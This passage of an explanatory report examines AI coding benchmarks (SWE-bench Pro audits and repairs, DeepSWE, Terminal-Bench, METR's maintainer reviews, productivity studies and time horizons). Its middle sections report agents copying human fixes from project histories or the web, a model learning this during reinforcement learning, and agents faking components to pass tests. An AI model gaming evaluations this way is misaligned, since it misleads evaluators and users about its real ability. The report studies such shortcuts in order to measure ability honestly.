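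The best evidence on scaffolds comes from a repaired version of the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but changed the score of a weaker model, Inkling, by 7.5. The two stronger models solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for their scores to differ. The scaffold had a larger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

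Better models probably account for most of the rise from 41.8%, because strong models now do well even in simple scaffolds. But scores on Pro can also rise without any gain in skill, because some tests accept incomplete work and some agents looked up the answers.

### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI first ran an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and earlier model attempts. It flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

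Both reviews found faults already known from Verified: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, and tests that cover too little and so let incomplete work pass. They also found misleading prompts, which contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task in which the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Dan and colleagues found an example of low coverage in flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The agent has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests only check what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

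OpenAI had a commercial motive to criticise SWE-bench Pro, because its models often trailed Anthropic's on it. But Scale AI, which had reason to defend its own benchmark, later repaired or removed far more tasks than OpenAI had called broken.

### A ceiling near 76%

As with Verified, the audit implies a limit on what an agent could score through honest, correct work. Low-coverage tests do not lower this limit, because a correct patch still passes them. The agent-assisted review listed low coverage as the main fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), which leaves 170 broken tasks that may reject correct work. An agent that solved all the other tasks would score 76.7% (561 of 731). The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault in 69 tasks (9.4%), which leaves 180 that may reject correct work and puts the limit at 75.4%.

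Both figures assume that tasks whose main fault is low coverage have no other faults. The engineers often gave one task several labels, so some of their 69 tasks probably have unfair tests as well. If all of them did, the ceiling would drop to 65.9%. Faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag would lower it further.

A "broken" task can still be solvable. One developer's informal audit of all 731 tasks estimated that 15 to 24% were unsolvable, which would put the maximum possible score between 76% and 85%.

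The reported 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks. If an agent solved every task that accepts correct work, it would still have to pass 26 to 36 of the 170 to 180 unfair ones (15 to 20%) to reach that score. Good guesses might explain that many, but they less plausibly explain the 87.1% that Claude Opus 4.8 reached in tests by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. That score would require passing nearly half of the unfair tasks.

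### Answers in the project's history

Some agents on Verified had copied the human patch from a project's change history. Agents could originally read this history in Pro's test environments too, and those with internet access could also find the patch on the project's public website.

For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor researcher Naman Jain had a model read the logs of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without showing it which had passed. Jain reports that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the stored history in 9%.

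Jain then removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just below the ceiling calculated above. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

Opus 4.8 looked up the repair in roughly 400 successful attempts, but its score fell by only about 100 tasks when it could no longer do so. It could evidently have solved most of the others unaided. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another frontier model, which copied the human solution on 351 solved tasks and still solved 237 of them after they blocked its access to GitHub.

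The 73.0% score is therefore better evidence of skill than the 87.1%, and it is still 31 points above GPT-5's 41.8%. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because the scaffolds differed and GPT-5's run did not have the same restrictions. Jain notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for answers more often when told to work without stopping.

Training can encourage this behaviour. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, describes how one of the company's models gained about 20 points on Pro over a weekend of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The model had learned to search the stored history for the answer. Its score reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but it did not improve in the same way on other benchmarks.

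Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed its selection of Pro tasks from its coding index in June 2026, only a month after adding them. According to The Decoder, it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Repairing the old tasks

Scale AI tried to repair the benchmark with Reflection AI, another AI company. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking suspect tasks. Dan and colleagues describe the revised version, released in October 2026, as a set of 642 tasks, 391 of which had received task-specific repairs. The team discarded 89 of the original 731 tasks, so the repairs and removals affected 480 tasks, or 66% of the original set.

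This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes small changes that may not have affected any grade. In 223 cases, the team changed only the files that control grading, for instance to run the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite.

If an instruction left out something that the tests required, the engineers added it to the instruction rather than rewriting the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then tried to solve the new version. The team accepted the repair only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

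In one repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner can't read an application's name, it has to use the folder name instead. Several agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. Once the instructions said to drop `.app`, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no earlier system had done. The researchers examined 27 such repairs. Before the repairs, every system had failed 18 of these tasks. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18, so many apparent limits of the models were faults in the instructions.

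The team also cut off internet access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Agents that could not download a software component sometimes made a fake one outside their patch, so the patch passed in the agent's environment but failed in the fresh copy.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Even the weakest of the eleven systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. For three reasons, 99.4% may not mean near-perfect software engineering. The public solutions are older than the models, so the models may have been trained on them. The researchers also used failed runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, so they were more likely to remove obstacles for these models than for others. Finally, the repairs added detail to instructions that were already detailed.

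Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, largely based on which ones models failed. Scores on these tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, and the systems rank differently than on the full set. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set (94.9% versus 93.2%) but far lower on the hard tasks (58.8% versus 88.2%).

### Benchmarks with new tasks

Repairing a public task does not remove its solution from public view. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, avoids this problem with 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. The tasks ask for changes to 91 real open-source projects, but the makers never submitted their solutions to those projects, so the solutions do not appear in the project histories. According to Epoch AI, agents work without internet access, and a hand-written program grades each task by checking what the software does, without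 requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* lists five programming languages, adding Rust to the four in Pro.

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark too. LLM Reference, a website that collects published results, lists 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic and Moonshot, which make these models, ran the tests themselves. Moonshot used a different scaffold from the public leaderboard's, so the 1.2-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

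*SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses much longer tasks. It has only 20, in software engineering and neighbouring fields, but an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. In June 2026, frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of them. Agents tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of attempts, although the makers had reviewed the tests and environments for possible shortcuts. The benchmark can show that very long work is still difficult, but it cannot rank agents of similar ability because each task is worth five percentage points.

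Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, including machine learning, security and system administration, and uses test programs to grade the results. Because the tasks and their solutions are public, a second model reads the log of every passing attempt and gives a zero if the agent took the answer from elsewhere, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. In August 2026, leading models scored between 84% and 89% on version 2.1. A harder version with 66 tasks replaced it in the index in September, and version 4.1 updated the grading again in November, so a Terminal-Bench score is very hard to interpret without its version number.

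Artificial Analysis used DeepSWE for about four months before switching in October to FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* criticises Verified and Pro for testing whether code works but not whether it is good. FrontierCode grades changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Its average scores are ambiguous because an attempt gets zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% otherwise. An average of 60% could mean that 60% of attempts were perfect or that 86% were barely acceptable.

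### Rankings that disagree

If all these benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. The rankings can be compared using the model card for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, published in August 2026. An asterisk marks scores that a model's own maker produced.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (Qwen's corrected version) | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
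|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.7* | 56.6* | 73.5* | 86.6* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 73.0 | – | 88.8* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 60.6* | 21.6* | 40.7 | 74.5 |

FrontierSWE is another recent coding benchmark. Its column contains "dominance scores" calculated from the raw results, so Fable 5's score of 88.8 does not mean that it solved 88.8% of the tasks.

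GPT-5.6 Sol is 15.4 points behind Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro and 3 points ahead on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE lead could easily be due to chance, because the difference between two scores on its 113 tasks has a margin of error of almost 12 points if each model attempts each task once. The change of about 18 points between the two benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance.

The scaffold may have raised Fable 5's score on Pro. Qwen ran Pro in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models, whereas for DeepSWE it reported the better result from two scaffolds. CAIS had already found that OpenAI's models do worse outside Codex. Fable 5 may also have looked up answers. Qwen's notes mention measures against copying for NL2Repo-Bench but not for Pro. In Jain's tests, the newer Claude models generally gained more from open access than OpenAI's did. A third possibility is that Fable 5 is better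 at following Pro's long specifications.

Two repaired versions of the same benchmark can give very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.6% of Qwen's corrected version of Pro and 95.5% of the version by Dan and colleagues, who ran it in Codex. Dan and colleagues removed 89 tasks, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Even if the model had failed all 89 in Qwen's version, excluding them would raise its score there only to about 74%. The remaining 20 points or so must come from the other repairs, the scaffold and differences in how the two teams ran the test.

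Artificial Analysis's ranking changed when it replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. After the switch, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73.

The gap between the two Qwen models varies the most between benchmarks. Qwen3.7-Max is 7 points behind Qwen3.8-Max on Pro but 35 points behind on DeepSWE. The same company ran both models, so differences between testers cannot explain this. The older model may have seen Pro's public solutions in training, or DeepSWE may require skills that Pro hardly tests. Either way, someone who saw only the Pro scores would have badly overestimated how well Qwen3.7-Max handles new tasks.

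## Patches judged by maintainers and tools tried by working developers

Hidden tests check whether a patch works, but maintainers, who may have to work with the code for years, also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR has compared these two standards twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified.

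### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff read 15 of its patches, each for a different issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

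In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text by the characters a reader sees, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one character. The project has 26 tests for this function, and nearly all compare its output with the right answer. They cannot show whether the agent documented the function, followed the project's formatting rules or wrote tests of its own.

Four of the 15 patches had passed the maintainers' tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One did not do what the issue asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task. If that rough estimate is right, a passing patch still saved a good deal of work. But four patches are too few to give a reliable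 percentage, and both projects have very high standards.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

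The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. The researchers used the 31 that had failed only to check whether the tests reject good patches. In the main results, they counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before the repair. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They could not run the project's automated checks, so the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also asked them not to hold missing tests against a patch, which favoured the agents because the agents had not been told to write any.

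The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, to measure how much the maintainers' judgement varied. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches.

### Why maintainers rejected a third of the human patches

The rejected human patches were mostly fairly good. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. Around 85% of them scored at least 80%, so the reviewers must have considered at least half of the rejected ones nearly finished. METR concludes that the last step to acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing. The artificial setting may also have contributed to the rejections, since the maintainers were looking at old code without their usual tools.

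Reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches, and they would probably reject a similar share of AI patches of the same quality. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a normalised score of 34 / 68 = 50%. Test scores stay the same, because every human patch passes the tests and the divisor is 100%.

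Dividing a model's acceptance rate by 0.68 gives the share of its patches that are as good as human ones, provided maintainers accept 68% of such patches and none of the rest. In practice they probably accept some worse patches too, so the normalised scores may be slightly too high.

The baseline is also uncertain, and the study's error bars don't include that uncertainty. With only 47 patches, the baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to a normalised score from 42% to 62%.

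### A gap of 24 points

On average, the five models' agents passed the hidden tests on about 56% of the tasks. Maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, or just over 30% after normalisation. Maintainers accepted fewer than four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten human patches. After allowing for noise in the reviews, METR says roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

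The table shows how the gap depends on the projects and models included. The last column shows how much faster test scores rose than acceptance rates, so a negative number means acceptance rose faster. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Gap between tests and maintainers, in points | Difference in gain per year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
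| All models and projects, not normalised | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led at their release, normalised | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, normalised | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, normalised | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, normalised | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap itself is well established. It appears in all three projects, and at 24.2 points, it is about nine times its standard error. It also remains when the standard is lowered to accept patches that are more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

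The evidence that acceptance rises more slowly than test scores is much weaker. The difference of 9.6 points a year is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Without GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance. In scikit-learn, acceptance rises faster than test scores. The difference is larger before normalisation, at 15.5 points a year, but partly because maintainers reject some good patches. If they accept only 68% of good patches, even a perfect agent's acceptance rate would level off near 68%, which flattens the whole acceptance trend.

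### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet but had hardly any more patches accepted. Maintainers rejected many of its passing patches because of poor code quality, such as bad style or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

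GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as Opus 4 (60) and Sonnet 4.5 (63), but according to METR its code quality was substantially worse.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not work, which confirms the earlier finding that wrong code can pass some tests in Verified. Better instructions might prevent many of the rejections for style, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the patch in response to the reviewer's comments. The study also covers only three projects and one scaffold.

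No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for 2026 models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects such gaps to close fast. He reasons that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so a model that falls short by a factor of two to ten will soon catch up. He may well be right, but his argument assumes that acceptance by maintainers improves as quickly as the capabilities researchers usually measure. The study's own trend is too uncertain to show whether it does.

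### Has acceptance risen at all?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* offers a more pessimistic reading of the same data. Its author left out each model in turn, fitted a curve to the acceptance rates of the others, and used it to predict the missing rate. The error measure was the Brier score, here an average squared error, so lower is better. A rising line scored 0.0129, a single step up in late 2024 scored 0.0117, and a flat line scored 0.0100. The author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

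Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 points, so the flat line predicted acceptance rates only about one point better than the rising one. The method also puts sloped lines at a disadvantage when the sample is this small. When the oldest or newest model is left out, the line must extend beyond the remaining data, and a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The step has a similar problem because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model from before late 2024, and without it no data remain to set the lower level.

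The flat line that the reanalysis favors also implies no improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large increase in acceptance. The reanalysis is still a useful warning against reading a steady upward trend into these five acceptance rates. They are compatible with slow progress, with a single jump followed by a plateau, and probably with progress as fast as the test scores show.

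### One valid patch in 27, or faults in most hard tasks

The main results assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, were used to check this assumption. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that failed the tests but that a maintainer would accept. Yet OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that 59.4% of the 138 tasks in its audit were faulty, mostly because their tests could reject correct solutions.

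The choice of tasks is part of the explanation. OpenAI audited only tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, so faulty tasks were bound to be common among them. METR used failed patches left over from a pilot and a later check. These patches were not a random sample, but they could come from any task an agent had failed, including tasks that o3 solved every time.

The reviewers also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad for other reasons. In the Pylint task described earlier, a maintainer might not mind that an agent's code lacks a `get_annotation` function, but would still reject the patch if it produced incorrect diagrams or its code was clumsy.

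A rough calculation shows that both findings can be true. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty make up 16.4% of Verified. A model that passes two thirds of the benchmark fails about 33%, so up to half of its failures could be on faulty tasks. That would be about 13 of the 27 issues. If the agents' patches were correct on half of these despite failing the tests, and maintainers accepted those correct patches as often as they accepted AI patches that had passed, they would have accepted two or three. They accepted one, and chance can easily account for the difference.

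With only 27 issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. Applying that share to all the patches that failed the tests would cut the normalised gap from 24 points to about 12. The gap is therefore less precise than its standard error suggests, but unfair tests alone probably do not explain it.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

A patch that needs repairs may still save a developer time, and one that is ready to merge may save none if it takes too long to check. Researchers therefore have to observe developers at work to find out whether AI tools make them faster.

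Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers received $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each listed real tasks that their project needed and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

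The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They reported their time on each task, including the time spent on changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

with an adjustment for the difficulty that the developers had forecast. The result was +19%, so tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, which leaves the size of the slowdown very uncertain.

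The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them 143 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took 96. Experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, predicting average savings of 39% and 38% respectively. These errors are a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate how much AI helps them.

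The developers had to define their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several. This makes the trial unusually good evidence about cause and effect, though it supports only narrower conclusions about benchmarks. According to METR, the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of Verified without help, and the trial shows that a score in this range did not guarantee that developers would save time. The scores could still have been accurate, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, which made them hard to speed up, and they had to instruct the AI and check its work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They explicitly do not conclude that AI is useless to other developers or that later models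 would fail to help these ones.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect on speed.

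The researchers consider these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on the tools. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Each would have counted as a 90% time saving, so leaving such tasks out makes AI look less helpful than it is.

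Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks once they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a single task had taken. Pay had fallen to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which all developers do the same set of tasks. Assigning the tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks where AI helps most, but it would also make the trial more like a benchmark, because someone else would choose and describe the work.

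### A company that wanted to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

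The company reached its goal in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, had risen by a factor of 2.31.

Some of this growth might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rose by 60% and the comparison group's by 20%, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.6 / 1.2 = 1.33. The researchers' preferred estimate is a factor of 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

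Nobody assigned the tools at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial would provide. Developers who were becoming more productive for other reasons may have used AI more heavily, which would inflate the part of the gain that grew with use. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods are too cautious because they attribute the company-wide growth of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

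The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not show whether the additional code was worth having.

Meanwhile, the company came to rely less on human reviewers and more on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. This made a merge at the company in 2026 a much weaker sign of quality than a maintainer's decision to merge in METR's study. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. These records would not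 show slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This fits the results of Becker and colleagues, who studied developers working on large, mature projects. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified all come from mature projects, but a high score on it does not necessarily mean that developers on such projects gain the most from AI.

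Three leading Anthropic models came out during the period, so he and his colleagues tested whether better benchmark scores led to more output by looking for a jump after each release. They also tested August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent jump just as large. Output was rising so steadily that any date would have looked like a turning point. The study is good evidence that developers can produce much more with AI under favourable conditions, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, but it cannot show how much of the increase came from better models.

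### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers beyond the pull request, through the later stages of making software. It paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been an unreliable comparison, because many of them may have used AI without leaving a public trace.

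The researchers distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work under the developer's supervision; and agents that complete a task alone. Developers save their work in *commits*, small bundles of related changes. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding independent agents brought it to 180%.

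The effect of all three generations together shrinks towards the finished product:

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180%, but releases, which are versions of the software that developers package for others to use, increased by only 30%.

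Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to build. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output in the next stage, and σ measures how easily that output can replace effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that more code is a poor replacement for review and judgement. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

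If this is right, benchmarks miss the stages that limit output. A SWE-bench task corresponds to roughly one pull request whose goal somebody has already decided. An agent could solve every such task and still leave people to choose the features, combine the changes and decide when the software is ready. But the model assumes that people keep working as before. Developers who save time writing code could spend more time on review, and later agents might take over some of the remaining stages.

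The decline from 180% to 30% may also be partly due to the two figures describing different groups of developers. The researchers could calculate a percentage increase in releases only for developers who had already released something in the weeks before adopting AI, which excluded most of the sample. These developers are probably more active than average, and Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised the output of active developers less.

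Percentages like these can also differ greatly from the growth in total output, because each developer counts equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The study covers only public projects, so its results may not apply to companies' private code. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy period. The researchers tested for this with two tools unrelated to AI and found very small effects, which suggests that the bias is not large.

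They also looked at whether people were using more software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less strongly in Google Play. But total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise in any of these stores or on the download site SourceForge. Many of the additional apps had almost no users, either because they were not very good or because people had not yet discovered them.

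## METR's time horizon

A pass rate does not show how much work the tasks involve, and it is of little use for comparing the best agents once a benchmark is saturated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, which puts agents of very different ability on one scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

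METR plots this number against each model's release date, and the chart has been influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

### Timing people and testing agents

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps in a developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a varied set of software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench and are machine learning engineering problems that take eight hours each.

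| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics chip, aiming for a 30-fold speed-up |

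To measure how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do them while being timed. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

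People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. An agent that completes half of the long tasks is therefore not obviously half as good as the people METR timed. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, so some hard tasks may look shorter than they are if the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

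Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and software grades every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a score, such as the speed of a program, and to pass these the agent has to match a human result. In RE-Bench, it has to reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### From pass rates to hours

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. To describe this decline, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's results:

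P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted to the results. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task less weight the larger its family, so 16 variants of one task together have as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

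For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, at 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope, β. σ equals 0.8 when its input is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the difference between log₂ 289 and log₂ 27 is 3.42, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4. For a 16-hour task (960 minutes), log₂ 289 − log₂ 960 is −1.73. Multiplying by β gives −0.70, so the predicted success rate is σ(−0.70), or about 0.33.

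| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

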